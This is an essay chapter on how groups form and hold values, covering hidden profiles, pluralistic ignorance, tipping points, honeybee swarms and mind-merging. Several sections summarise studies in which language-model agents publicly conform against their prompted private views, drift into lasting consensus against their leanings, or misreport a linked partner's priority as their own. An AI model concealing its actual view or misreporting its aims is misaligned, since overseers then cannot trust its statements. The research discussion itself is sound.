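### Talking about what everyone knows

Groups also tend to discuss information that all their members already have. In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of students to choose between candidates for student president. When every member had all the information, most groups chose the best candidate. When the best candidate's strengths were scattered among the members, most groups chose someone else, even though they could have found the right answer by pooling what they knew.

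Suppose three councillors are choosing a doctor for the village. They all know the same four good things about Dr Hill. Together they know six good things about Dr Lund, but these are split among them, two each. So each councillor arrives preferring Hill by four points to two, although as a group they know more in Lund's favour.

If each councillor mentions any given fact they know with probability p, a fact that n of them know will come up with probability

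1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 0.4, a fact known to all three comes up 78% of the time, and a fact known to only one comes up 40%. On average the councillors will hear 3.1 points for Hill and 2.4 for Lund, so their discussion will tend to confirm the wrong choice even if nobody is afraid to speak. People make this worse by looking for information that supports their initial choice, as Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*.

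### Public agreement and private belief

A member who voices the majority's view may or may not have been persuaded of it. Esser describes Clark McCauley's reanalysis of Janis's cases. McCauley concluded that members agreed in public with the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions without accepting them in private, but that in the other four cases he classed as groupthink, members came to believe what the group said.

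In pluralistic ignorance, most members of a group privately reject a norm but go along with it because each thinks most others accept it. In 1968, for example, white Americans overestimated one another's support for segregation. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) cites another case, in which college students overestimated how comfortable their peers were with heavy drinking. Telling people what others privately think has quickly changed behaviour in several such cases.

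YS tested whether AI agents would behave this way. Groups of 20 agents discussed policies such as a compulsory return to the office. The prompts gave 16 agents a private opinion against the policy and four an opinion in favour. The opponents' prompts also stated that most people seemed to support the policy and that the agent wanted to fit in. Across eight language models, between 64% and 94% of the opponents didn't oppose the policy in public.

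Some of this conformity was obedience to the prompt. Without the remark about other people's support and the instruction to fit in, conformity ranged from 52% to 92%. The automatic scoring also counted neutral remarks as conforming, so some of these agents may only have been noncommittal. However, human raters who checked the least conformist model's discussions found more conformity than the software had. After the discussion, agents from three models also underestimated private opposition. Their average estimates ranged from 42% to 66%, when the actual figure was 80%.

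YS then had one participant object openly and ask whether anyone else felt the same. For seven of the eight models, this produced a large rise in opposition in at most 26% of discussions. Announcing an anonymous poll that showed 80% opposition had the same effect in 36% of discussions with Llama 3.3 70B but in none with Kimi-K2.7. These agents' private opinions were only lines in a prompt, so it is hard to say what, if anything, they were concealing.

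### What remains inside an agent that gives in

Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, examined the models' internal activity instead. They used questions with an unstated intermediate step. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands, a model has to identify the country as Spain before it can answer Madrid. An agent first answered correctly, then read several scripted agents all giving a wrong answer, such as Rome. When the agent answered again, Ni and Zou used a technique called the Jacobian lens to estimate which words the model's internal activity was close to producing.

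In three of the four models, agents that had switched to the wrong answer still represented the original step, the equivalent of "Spain". It appeared among the 100 highest-ranked word fragments 85, 22 and 24 percentage points more often than an unrelated place or institution. In the fourth model, the difference was only 3 points. When Ni and Zou hid the agent's own earlier answer, the difference was between 25 and 43 points in all four models. In two of the models, artificially strengthening the original step brought back the original answer in 41% and 19% of cases, compared with 8% and 9% for an unrelated step. In the other two, it had no effect.

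Ni and Zou do not claim that these agents still believed their first answer, because a model can get from the Sagrada Familia to Spain just by processing the question again. Their method can also miss the original step. When a coordinator ordered agents to report a particular answer, that step was hard to detect in most of the models, even though an order gives an agent no reason to change its mind about the answer. When agents debated freely, counting the answers read from their internal activity was generally no more accurate than counting the answers they gave.

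### What a consensus on values may hide

As List noted, a consensus that members privately reject is likely to be fragile. Suppose the villagers all say at meetings that the tannery's jobs matter more than health, but most say it only because they think everyone else believes it. A single secret ballot could reverse the village's position. Someone who had attended every meeting would have misjudged both what the villagers valued and how stable their agreement was.

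But removing the pressure doesn't always bring the old values back. The people in Colorado had changed their views in their anonymous answers too, so they would probably have kept the new views at home. Values can change and still count as stable if the collective would accept the reasons for the change. It is unclear whether this change meets that condition, because some participants might have endorsed it on reflection, while others might have reconsidered on learning that they had heard mostly one side.

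Comparing members' public and private answers is a useful check, but it reveals only disagreement that members still have. It is less reliable for AI agents, because an agent's "private" answer is another response to a prompt. Mansuri and colleagues, who collected such answers, say they do not claim to know what a language model believes. Ni and Zou's method doesn't depend on what an agent says, but they tested it only on factual questions. An agent that gives way on a question of value may retain more or less of its original view than one that gives way on a question of fact.

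### When discussion improves judgment

Pressure to agree doesn't make discussion useless. Mansuri and colleagues built a model of when a group that talks will do better than one that just votes. Each member has a private answer, right or wrong, and states an answer in public. A member who disagrees with the surrounding majority withholds their view and repeats the majority's with probability c. If they do, they come to believe it with probability a. Members who state their own view may reconsider when they hear disagreement, and γ measures how much more often this leads them to the right answer than to the wrong one. A small minority with the right answer will grow if

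(1 − c) × γ > c × a

so c has to be below a critical rate,

c* = γ / (γ + a)

If γ is 0.6 and a is 0.5, the critical rate of withholding dissent is about 55%. When members withhold dissent 40% of the time, the left side is 0.36 and the right side is 0.20, so the correct minority grows. When they withhold it 70% of the time, the left side is 0.18 and the right side is 0.35, so the minority shrinks and eventually disappears. If members never come to believe what they say under pressure, a is zero, and the group can get stuck on the wrong answer only if nobody ever voices dissent. If hearing disagreement leads people to the wrong answer as often as to the right one, γ is zero and speaking up doesn't help.

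Mansuri and colleagues tested this with teams of agents from nine language models, on problems like the choice between Dr Hill and Dr Lund. Teams gained less from discussion the further their rate of withholding was above their critical rate. Telling agents to value cohesion made them withhold more. In a follow-up with four models, making agents always repeat the majority's answer nearly eliminated the gain from discussion. Making them always state their own view helped only one model. The other three already gave the same answers in public and in private.

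Models that reason before answering withheld dissent less often, but they adopted the majority's answer more readily and shared mostly evidence that favoured their own choice. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, shared more of the decisive evidence and gained more from discussion. Soffer and colleagues found that reasoning reduced conformity, but their models could answer every question alone, while the teams described here needed facts that only some members had.

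*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) reports that a unanimous wrong group overturned 22.8% of correct multiple-choice answers across 23 models, and 71.0% when the models had to recall a fact without options. Instructions to resist the group also made models reject it when it was right, so making members more stubborn isn't a remedy. An agent that sees only other agents' answers has little basis for telling whether the group is right, which is a reason to have members exchange evidence as well.

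Groups can benefit from discussion and still fail to use much of what their members know. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) compared groups of language models with groups of people on a logic puzzle. In most runs, discussion improved the models' answers on average, but the models followed majorities more than people did, used less of the information that only one member had, and settled on an answer sooner.

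Questions of value may have no right answer for γ to measure, but a discussion can still leave members better or worse informed. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) had agents discuss ethical problems and news stories. As the agents' positions converged, up to 72% of the facts needed to understand the issue dropped out of the discussion. Their final positions still reflected the leanings of the underlying language models.

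## Can a collective's values be tipped, and do they recover?

A collective that has agreed under pressure may later return to what its members would have favoured on their own, or it may keep the agreed view until something changes it. A tipping point is the level of disturbance beyond which a collective moves to a different lasting consensus.

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter gave each person a threshold, the share of the group that must act before that person joins in. He imagined 100 people in a square, with thresholds of 0%, 1%, 2% and so on up to 99%. The person with the 0% threshold breaks a window, the person with the 1% threshold follows, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If someone with a 2% threshold replaces the person with the 1% threshold, the riot ends after one broken window. The two crowds differ by only one person, but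 a newspaper would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker in the second.

If F(x) is the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, and r(t) is the share rioting at time t, then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

and the riot stops growing when F(r) = r. Granovetter tried thresholds that followed a bell curve around an average of 25. As he widened the curve, the final number of rioters crept up to about six, and then jumped to nearly 100 when the standard deviation passed 12.2. The average threshold never changed. Granovetter concluded that it is hazardous to infer what people want from what their group does.

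### Committed minorities

Granovetter's crowd has no established practice to overturn. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested what it takes to change one. They put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired members at random and asked both to name a face in a picture. Each pair earned money if their names matched and lost some if they didn't. Each group soon settled on a single name.

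The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name. In five groups, the confederates made up less than 25% of the total, and on average 6% of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the other five, the confederates made up between 25% and 31%, and at least 72% of the others switched. In one case, a single extra confederate determined whether most of the others switched.

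Centola and colleagues explain this with a model in which people choose the name most likely to match their partner's, judging by their last dozen or so rounds. Suppose a quarter of the group always uses the new name. At any time, about 1.4% of the other members will, by chance, have seen it in at least seven of their last 12 rounds. Those members switch to the new name, so others become more likely to see it too.

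The researchers don't expect the 25% tipping point to hold everywhere. In the model, a smaller minority can tip people with shorter memories. Other studies have proposed figures from 10% to 40%, and some historical accounts credit minorities as small as 0.3% with causing change. *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (Iacopini, Petri and colleagues, 2021) describes a model in which the tipping point is very small when people seldom change their views. It also depends on how many people meet at once.

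### Conventions among AI agents

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran a similar game with language models. Each group had 24 copies of one model, and two copies scored points when they picked the same letter from a list of ten. Each copy had a record of its last five rounds but wasn't told that it belonged to a group. With three of the four models, the whole group was using one letter by about round 15.

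The letters were equally good, but some won far more often than others, even when single agents had no preference among them. The researchers traced this in a game with only two letters, Q and M. Copies of Llama 3.1 70B picked each about half the time in their first round, but by their third, they responded differently to mirror-image histories: an agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M 85% of the time, while with the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time. The group's preference came from how its members reacted to experience, so testing an agent with no history would not have revealed it.

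Critics suspected that the models recognised the game from their training data and reproduced its known result. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) disputes this. Recognising the game could explain why the agents agreed, but it explains less convincingly why different models favoured different letters.

Tipping points varied much more than in the experiment with people. The share of committed agents needed to overturn a consensus ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the weaker letter on their own. In *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), 3% of a group could move it from one word to another, but moving it back took more than 63%. How firmly a group holds a convention therefore depends heavily on the alternative.

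De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025) removed the points and the memory in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*. Each agent read a list of everyone else's current choice between two meaningless options and then made its own. Whether a group agreed depended on how strongly its model followed the majority, and this tendency usually weakened as the group grew. Agreement became unlikely beyond about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Because the options meant nothing, the agents had no views of their own that could conflict with the majority's.

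### Conformity against leaning

De Marzo and colleagues supplied such views in their 2026 study, the one in which groups of Gemma agents could end up united against their own leaning on gender. They tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions, from open or closed borders to pizza or pasta. For each combination, they measured how often an agent in a group of 50 chose the first opinion, given how the others were split. Almost all the results fitted one formula:

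P = ½[tanh(β(m + h)) + 1]

Here m is the first opinion's lead, the share of agents who hold it minus the share who hold the other. h is the agents' own leaning, positive if they favour the first opinion. β is how strongly agents conform. At zero they choose at random, and at high values they follow even a small majority. tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1, and El and colleagues' model of friendly and unfriendly neighbours also uses it.

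Since the formula adds h to m, a leaning works like extra votes. Agents with h = 0.2 behave as unbiased agents would if the first opinion's lead were 20 points larger. When they see a 60–40 majority for the second opinion, their leaning and the majority cancel out, and they are equally likely to choose either opinion.

To find where a group settles, count a choice of the first opinion as +1 and of the second as −1. An agent's average choice is then 2P − 1, or tanh(β(m + h)). The group stops moving when this equals the current lead:

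m = tanh(β(m + h))

A resting point lasts only if the group returns to it after a small disturbance. Near a resting point, a small change in the lead changes the average choice by β(1 − m²) times as much. If that factor is below 1, the disturbance dies out, and if it is above 1, the disturbance grows. A consensus against the agents' leaning therefore stops being possible when β(1 − m²) = 1, which means m² = 1 − 1/β. Putting this into the equation for m gives the strongest leaning that such a consensus can withstand:

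h_c = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) × artanh(√(1 − 1/β))

where artanh reverses tanh. At β = 2, this is 0.707 − 0.441, or about 0.27. If β is 1 or less, conformity is too weak to hold any group against its leaning.

The table applies these equations to very large groups with β = 2.

| Leaning (h) | Agent picks the favoured opinion when others are evenly split | Starting share the other opinion needs to win | Share it then keeps |
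|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 60% | 97% |
| 0.2 | 69% | 71% | 94% |
| 0.3 | 77% | It can't win | – |

A group of agents with leanings of 0.2 can get stuck on the opinion its members like less, while a group with leanings of 0.3 always recovers, even though the two kinds of agent would look fairly similar if tested one at a time. In smaller groups, chance also matters, so those that start near the dividing line may go either way. Chance could even free a stuck group, though the expected wait grows very quickly with group size.

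For more than 60% of the opinion pairs, the formula predicted that a group of Gemma 3 27B agents could maintain a consensus on the side they liked less. The figure was about 60% for a Gemini 2.5 model and 30% for GPT-5 mini. De Marzo and colleagues tested these predictions on 20 random pairs for each model, starting groups with 95% of agents on the side they liked less. Groups generally stayed there when the formula predicted they would and recovered when it didn't.

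Rewording the prompt didn't change the shape of the curve, but it changed β and h enough to move some pairs across the boundary. Larger models also tended to follow the majority more than smaller ones from the same family. Hashemi and colleagues found the opposite with songs, where more capable models copied less. Their agents could read the lyrics, though, while these agents saw only one another's opinions and answered with little or no reasoning.

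### A memory that no member has

De Marzo and colleagues also added agents that never changed their opinion. On the gender question, 35 of these agents turned a group of 50 ordinary Gemma agents against its leaning, and the group did not revert after they left. On the choice between renewable and non-renewable energy, 225 such agents moved the group only while they were present.

Physicists call the first result hysteresis, which means that a system's state depends on its history as well as the forces now acting on it. For example, an iron bar can stay magnetic after someone takes the magnet away. To measure the effect, the researchers gradually changed the bloc from 30 agents on one side to 30 on the other, and then back. With the same bloc present, the group could hold either opinion, depending on which side had been stronger before.

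No agent remembered any of this, or even its own last answer. The only record of the past was the list of current opinions, which each agent read and usually copied.

The same equations show how large a bloc has to be. If there are z unyielding agents for every ordinary one, the lead that everybody sees is

(m + zs) / (1 + z)

where s is +1 if the bloc supports the first opinion and −1 if it supports the second. With β = 2 and h = 0.2, a bloc of about 20 can push 50 agents away from the opinion they favour. After the bloc leaves, two or three unyielding agents on the other side would be enough to bring them back. A group can therefore be stuck and still be easy to rescue, if somebody notices.

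Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, found a similar effect in groups of 30 agents considering claims about the next day's temperature in Boston. Establishing a claim required a bloc of permanent believers, but all the other agents kept believing it after the bloc was gone. This difference was largest for the least plausible temperatures, which were the hardest to establish but almost as easy to keep as the others. The prompt told agents when they already held a belief, so a tendency to stick with it may have contributed. Both models were small.

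### Larger groups, surer outcomes

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied how a group's size affects its choice. They again used the word-matching game, with agents choosing between two words and remembering the last five rounds. For four models and eleven pairs of words, they recorded how likely an agent was to pick each word after every possible history. They used these probabilities to simulate very large groups without running the model for each choice.

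Interaction sometimes amplified a leaning that individual agents already had, but it could also create or reverse one. GPT-4o agents were neutral between "White" and "African" on their own, but groups of them favoured "African". Llama agents on their own preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". The direction also depended on the model. Individual agents from all four models had nearly the same leaning between "her" and "his", yet groups of Qwen and Phi agents usually chose "her" and groups of GPT and Llama agents usually chose "his".

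Larger groups were more predictable. GPT-4o agents settled on "African" 60% of the time in groups of three, 72% in groups of ten, 98% in groups of 100, and essentially always in groups of 1,000. The size at which the result became certain ranged from two agents, for Llama choosing between "short" and "tall", to about 10,000, for Qwen choosing between "Black" and "White". A few chance early matches can decide the outcome in a small group, but chance averages out as groups grow, so the outcome comes to depend on a slight bias in how agents respond to their histories. However, large groups of Llama agents never agreed on "old" or "young".

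For some pairs of words, according to the theory, a consensus on either word would last, even though large groups that start with empty memories always settle on the same word. If something moved such a group to the other word, it could stay there. Repeated runs from a fresh start would not reveal this, because they would all end on the same word.

The effect of size on conformity is less clear. In the 2025 study of meaningless options, agents generally followed the majority less in larger groups. In the 2026 study, conformity held steady or rose slightly as groups grew to as many as 500 agents, and the agents' own leanings weakened, so larger groups might get stuck more easily. The studies used different models and kinds of question, and either could explain the conflicting results.

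### How far the results reach

De Marzo et al. and Flint et al. gave agents two options and no chance to argue. Each group in both studies contained only copies of one model, which may exaggerate conformity. Soffer et al. found that models follow a majority from their own family more readily than one from another family, and He et al. found that mixed groups reach consensus more slowly.

But mixing models doesn't guarantee a balanced result. In *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026), large, medium and small models from the same family each began with a different label. In the sample run shown for each family, the whole group ended up using the large model's label. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) tested groups that combined agents with more random answers and agents with less random ones. In theory, this makes a group's shifts less abrupt, but it reduced the measured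 bias by only about 2% on two tasks.

The agents in these studies could also see or meet everyone else. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) placed 16 agents in networks where each had only three contacts. Centralised networks tended to settle into several lasting local conventions, and did so faster when the agents had longer memories. In decentralised networks, agents with longer memories settled more slowly. A collective with this kind of structure may never form the single consensus that the equations describe.

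Most of the models were small or are now old, but newer ones can be swayed too. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026) gave agents firmly opposed personas and let them influence one another. Gemini 3.7 Flash agents stayed in two camps, while GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5 agents abandoned their assigned positions. Those positions came from a prompt, so the result doesn't show that agents would give up a leaning acquired in training.

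De Marzo et al. and Flint et al. also measure "misalignment" only against the agents' own leanings. Flint et al. state that this doesn't directly correspond to a departure from human values. If a model had a harmful leaning, a group stuck on the opposite view might be better for people than one that recovered.

### Stable or merely stuck?

After an outside bloc turns a group against its leaning, the group meets most of the requirements for stable values. Its new consensus lasts, and it survives both small disturbances and changes of membership. Agents without memories are interchangeable, so fresh copies could replace all of them one by one without changing the consensus. In the example with β = 2 and h = 0.2, the group would recover only if newcomers who held the favoured opinion replaced about a quarter of the members at once.

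The group lacks an acceptable reason for the change. Alice and Bob at least agreed in advance to the rule that later shifted their robot's goal, whereas the Gemma agents had no prior agreement, and their only basis for changing was what the others currently supported.

But conformity also helps to hold a group to the opinion its members favour, so persistence alone can't show whether a consensus reflects that opinion or an earlier majority. Restarting the group from an even split is a better test, because if it returns to the same view, the earlier majority wasn't the cause. Questioning members separately is less reliable, since Flint and colleagues found group preferences that single agents didn't have. Neither test shows whether the preference is good.

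Some choices are worth making just because everyone else makes them. A driver who keeps left because others do isn't stuck in any troubling sense, even if the country chose the left by accident. The same is true of the people naming faces in Centola and colleagues' experiment, who were paid to match, but the Gemma agents gained nothing by matching. Other people's agreement is at best weak evidence about whether health matters more than jobs, so a village that holds its view only because of that agreement is stuck in the troubling sense.

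Recovery isn't always a good sign either. A group that returns to its leaning after every disturbance may be ignoring good arguments as well as stubborn blocs. The confederates in Centola and colleagues' experiment gave no reasons for their new name, but real campaigners usually give reasons for their cause. Suppose a committed quarter of the villagers gets the tannery closed. The village's values could count as stable despite the change if the medical report persuaded the other villagers, but not if they went along only because of how many people wanted it closed. A record of how many people held each view at each meeting might look the same in both cases.

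## Would merging minds more closely solve the problem?

So far, the members of a collective have had to judge one another's views from votes, statements or lists of opinions. If they could feel one another's worries directly, nobody could pretend to agree, and they might stop wanting different things. Danaher and Petersen argue that people should be open to such a future and have reasons to want it. Their "hivemind" is a group whose members together form an additional agent that matters morally.

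### Sharing experiences and sharing aims

Danaher and Petersen distinguish two ways in which minds can unite. In rational unity, the group forms a single rational agent with shared beliefs, desires and intentions. In phenomenological unity, the members share experiences, so that in some sense they see, hear or taste the same thing. Both come in degrees, depending on how much the members share and for how long. A well-run company can have a lot of rational unity even though its employees share no sensations.

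Shared experience doesn't guarantee rational unity either. Suppose Ana and Ben, who disagreed about the tannery, could feel what everyone in the village feels, including the tightness in the chest from the smoke and the fear of losing a job. This would help them compare how much each villager stands to lose, which Harsanyi thought people could only estimate. But they would still have to choose between adding up the losses and putting the worst-off villager first, and they might choose differently.

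The closest real case to merged minds is Krista and Tatiana Hogan, twins whose brains are joined at the thalamus, a relay centre deep in the brain. *When Two Become One* (Zohny and Savulescu, 2024) reports that each twin can describe what the other's eyes see, and that Krista reacts with distaste when Tatiana eats certain foods. If so, the twins can share a taste without both liking it. No test can show directly whether they share one conscious experience or have two similar ones. The twins also say they talk to each other silently, but Zohny and Savulescu know of no test of this.

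### The case for a hivemind

Danaher and Petersen give four reasons for merging minds. It would remove the mental barrier that remains even between the closest couples. It would help people solve problems too big for one mind, as scientific teams already do when no member understands their whole paper. It would make people more impartial, because much selfishness comes from thinking of oneself as separate. And it could give life more meaning by making people part of something larger that might outlive them.

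The argument from impartiality bears most directly on a collective's values. A mind that drew no distinction between its members would have no reason to favour any of them. But Lyreskog and colleagues point out that a collective mind could be partial too. For instance, it might treat its members equally but care little about anyone outside.

Danaher and Petersen also answer three objections. One is that people can't simply give up being individuals. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues that we each have to form a single plan from our motives because we have only one body to act with, and that this makes each of us a separate agent. Danaher and Petersen reply that technology could change this practical fact. They add that some people, including many Buddhists, already reject the idea of a lasting self.

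Another objection is that communist regimes put the group first and caused great misery. Danaher and Petersen answer that those regimes wanted equality rather than a single mind, and that nobody should force people to merge.

It is unclear whether anyone can validly agree to stop being an individual, which may seem like agreeing to become a slave. Danaher and Petersen think a complete merger is closer to voluntary euthanasia, because a slave loses their freedom but keeps a sense of self, while a complete merger ends the separate self. They suggest people try milder forms of merging first.

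These replies support the choice to merge, but they give less reason to think that closer links would produce the rational unity that a collective needs to have coherent values.

### Whose desires would a linked pair act on?

Lyreskog and colleagues warn that a brain link could give someone a new desire whose origin no one could identify. Zohny and Savulescu imagine a woman called Sarah whose partner stimulates her brain to make her feel more attached whenever she begins to doubt the relationship. She takes the feeling for her own. Zohny and Savulescu also worry that one partner could be "locked out" of a merged mind while the other decides what it says and does. Such a pair might never contradict itself, but only because one partner controlled it.

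If both partners keep a say, they may disagree about, for example, whether to take an antidepressant or end the link. Zohny and Savulescu also describe a couple who merge completely but separate for a few hours each week. The merged mind wants the antidepressant, but the separated partners don't. Zohny and Savulescu think doctors could handle this case by weighing the interests of the merged mind and each partner, which would mean that the merger had added a third party to the dispute.

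Merging also makes it harder to say whether values are stable. Before merging, Sarah could leave instructions to disconnect her if her core values changed. The merged mind might be happy with its new values and refuse to be disconnected. Whether the change counts as acceptable then depends on whether it is judged by Sarah's values before the merger or the merged mind's values after it. A gradual merger would let the partners judge each step by values they still held, though many acceptable steps could add up to a change they would have rejected at the start.

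In *Mine or Yours?*, Xu (2026) tested whether linked AI models can tell their own aims from their partner's. Two copies of a language model each read a card that assigned it a priority for choosing a delivery service, such as speed or reliability. Xu then let one copy read the other's internal memory directly. When asked which priority it had been assigned at the start, the copy gave its partner's in about 49% of answers, in both models tested. It never did this without the link, or when the partner sent a signed text message instead.

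With a stronger link, one copy that had earlier picked the most reliable service wrote that it had picked the fastest because speed mattered most to it. Labelling the partner's memory with the partner's name barely helped. Placing that memory before the copy's own, instead of at the same positions, reduced the error rate to 5% in one model but only to 43% in the other.

Both models were small, neither had been trained to use the link, and their priorities were only lines on a card. Linked people might do much better. Still, the result points to a problem for any group that hopes to judge well by merging. A member who mistakes a partner's view for their own can't treat it as a second opinion, or discount it if the partner proves unreliable.

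### Joined and divided brains

The people in the BrainNet experiment could tell their partners apart. The receiver saw a flash for a sender's "yes" and nothing for a "no". *BrainNet* (Jiang, Stocco and colleagues, 2019) reports that five groups of three got 81% of their blocks right, against 50% expected from guessing. The software made one sender's signals wrong in 10 of the 16 trials, and the receivers learned to rely more on the other sender.

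They could learn this because the two signals arrived separately and the game showed whether each block had fitted. People using a link to share judgments about health and jobs would have no such feedback. All three players also wanted the same thing, so the experiment can't show how a link would affect people whose aims conflict.

Members of a collective can even succeed together without knowing about one another. Lyreskog and colleagues describe an experiment in which three monkeys, each unaware of the others, successfully used their brain signals to move a marker to a target in a three-dimensional space. Each monkey controlled two of the three directions, and all of them got a treat when the marker reached the target. Their aims fitted together because the experimenters rewarded them all for the same result.

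Linking brains can also make them specialise. *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* describes two monkeys that shared control of a virtual arm, one setting its horizontal position and the other its vertical position. They made fewer errors this way, and each monkey's brain came to respond less to the direction the other controlled.

Surgeons have done the reverse of merging minds by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain. Zohny and Savulescu recount a famous case in which researchers asked each half of a boy's brain about his future. The right half chose racing driver and the left half chose draftsman. His answers are only weak evidence that the fibres had been holding two sets of aims together, since he was one boy and children often change their minds about careers. People born without these fibres also have relatively few problems, apparently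 because their brains use other pathways.

When researchers show a word only to the right half of such a patient's brain, the patient's left hand can pick out the matching object. Because the left half usually controls speech, the patient reports having seen nothing, yet may make up a reason for the choice. Zohny and Savulescu suggest that a fully merged couple might similarly contain two streams of consciousness, with only one able to report its experience. The merged mind could then explain its values fluently and consistently while leaving out what the other stream wanted.

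### How honeybees agree

Honeybee swarms agree on a new nest site, and usually pick the best one, without merging their judgments. When a colony divides, several hundred scouts search for sites and advertise the ones they find by dancing, longer for better sites. According to *How Approaches to Animal Swarm Intelligence Can Improve the Study of Collective Intelligence in Human Teams*, most of the bees never visit any site, and most of the others visit only one.

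List, Elsholtz and Seeley (2008), in *Independence and interdependence in collective decision making*, simulated 200 scouts choosing among five sites. The probability that a scout who isn't dancing will next visit site j and dance for it is

pⱼ = (1 − λ)πⱼ + λfⱼ

where πⱼ is her chance of finding the site on her own, fⱼ is the share of scouts now dancing for it, and λ is how strongly the dances guide her. However she finds a site, she inspects it herself, and her own assessment sets how long she dances. The table shows how often the best site won clearly, with more than twice as many dancers as the runner-up and over a fifth of all scouts dancing.

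| Influence of others' dances (λ) | Accurate scouts | Error-prone scouts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.4% | 2.8% |
| 0.5 | 41.6% | 37.6% |
| 0.8 | 98.4% | 79.6% |

The accurate scouts' assessments were typically within about 20% of a site's true quality, while the others were often wrong by a factor of two or more. Strong influence therefore helped even when the scouts were poor judges. Without any influence, no site clearly won. When scouts copied dances without assessing the sites, they still reached agreement, but in one run they agreed on the second-worst site. The bees' influence on each other works well because it affects which sites they inspect, while each bee still judges quality for itself.

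A swarm also has to settle on one site when two are equally good. Seeley and colleagues (2011) offered swarms two identical nest boxes and painted the scouts from each box a different colour. Scouts sometimes butted a dancing bee with their heads while giving a short vibrating signal, and after enough of these signals, the dancer stopped dancing. While the swarms were deciding, dancers received 213 signals from scouts who had visited the other box and 24 from scouts who had visited the same one.

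In the researchers' model, a swarm with too few of these signals stays divided between two equal sites. With enough of them, it picks one at random, but if one site is sufficiently better, it should pick that one. The signals work by silencing opponents, which Janis thought ruined human decisions. Silencing probably does less harm among bees because they inspect a site before dancing for it, and because a swarm that never agrees may never get a home.

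### Shared values, separate evidence

Merging seems to solve one problem but create another. If all members rank the options in the same way, the majority's ranking is the same as theirs, so the disagreement that Arrow's theorem depends on is gone. But if they also make the same errors, a thousand of them judge no better than one. The bees' example suggests that members could avoid both problems by sharing values but gathering and assessing evidence separately. List and colleagues assume this in their model, where scouts share one standard for a good nest and differ only in their information.

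Sharing values doesn't remove every contradiction. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cora all agree that the tannery should close if the smoke makes people ill and no filter can stop it. Ana believes both conditions are true, Ben only the first, and Cora only the second. Most of them then accept each condition, but most also reject closing the tannery. This is the same contradiction as before, although they now disagree only about facts. Their rankings of a park, a clinic and a school could also form a cycle if they disagreed about what each project would achieve.

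Shared values do make these contradictions easier to repair. If everyone uses the same utility function u, the group can average its members' probabilities instead of counting their votes. With weights w₁ to wₙ that add up to 1, the group's expected gain from choosing x over y is then

E[u(x) − u(y)] = w₁E₁[u(x) − u(y)] + … + wₙEₙ[u(x) − u(y)]

where E₁ is the expectation by member 1's beliefs, and so on. Each option has a single expected utility, so there can be no cycle. If every member expects x to be better than y, the group does too, which rules out the conflict that arose over the duel. Members who want the same outcome also have little reason to lie about what they know.

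Even a complete merger need not lose the evidence its members gathered earlier. A mind that inherited a hundred people's observations could do better than a hundred votes, for the same reason that villagers who share their filter trials do better than those who see only one another's purchases. But it would lose the members' separate interpretations, so if it misread the observations, nobody else would have read them differently.

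Sharing values has a similar drawback. Scouts' separate evidence can correct mistakes about a nest site, but not a mistake in their shared standard for a good nest. If every scout preferred a kind of site that had become dangerous, sending more scouts would only make the swarm more certain to choose one. Villagers should likewise be wary of merging their values before they have good reason to trust them. Even if values can't be mistaken, merging them could erase differences the villagers wanted to keep.

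Some variety in standards may even help a group choose. *Contextuality in Collective Intelligence* describes ants that differ in how good a nest must be before they recruit others to it. In a simulation, these differences let the colony choose the best nest without any ant having to compare two sites.

### Is a single mind any more coherent?

Defenders of merging can reply that full coherence is too strict a standard. Danaher and Petersen note that a couple's conflicting desires don't stop it from acting as one agent, since individuals have conflicting desires too. Zohny and Savulescu suggest that a healthy mind can be seen as a merger of specialised "mini-minds". Scientific American's *You Have a Hive Mind* compares the brain to a committee that considers many possible actions at once and suppresses all but one. When damage to the frontal lobes weakens this control, people may pick up and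 use a hairbrush or hammer just because it is in front of them.

The reply is right that a collective shouldn't have to meet a standard that no person meets, and List's account of group agents also allows for occasional lapses. But people can want two incompatible things and still have coherent values if they can settle which matters more and their choices fit together. Suppressing the losing options doesn't ensure this. Suppose a swarm's scouts had different standards and ranked three sites like Condorcet's factions. If the larger side always silenced the smaller, the swarm would choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Its preferences would form a cycle even though it acted as one each time.

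A person also has to resolve conflicts between their motives because, as Korsgaard argues, they have only one body to act with. A swarm has a similar reason to agree, since it has one queen and may lose her if it splits up. Linked people with separate bodies may lack such a reason, and could go on pursuing different plans however well they understood one another. If Ben earned his living at the tannery and Ana's child had asthma, each could feel the other's fear and still have something different to lose from the council's decision.

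## What follows for aligning collectives of AI systems?

If a developer trains one model and runs a thousand copies of it, the copies start with nearly the same values, unlike the members of any village. But people disagree about what those values should be, so somebody has to decide whose wishes the copies will serve. The copies may also drift from their initial values once they work together.

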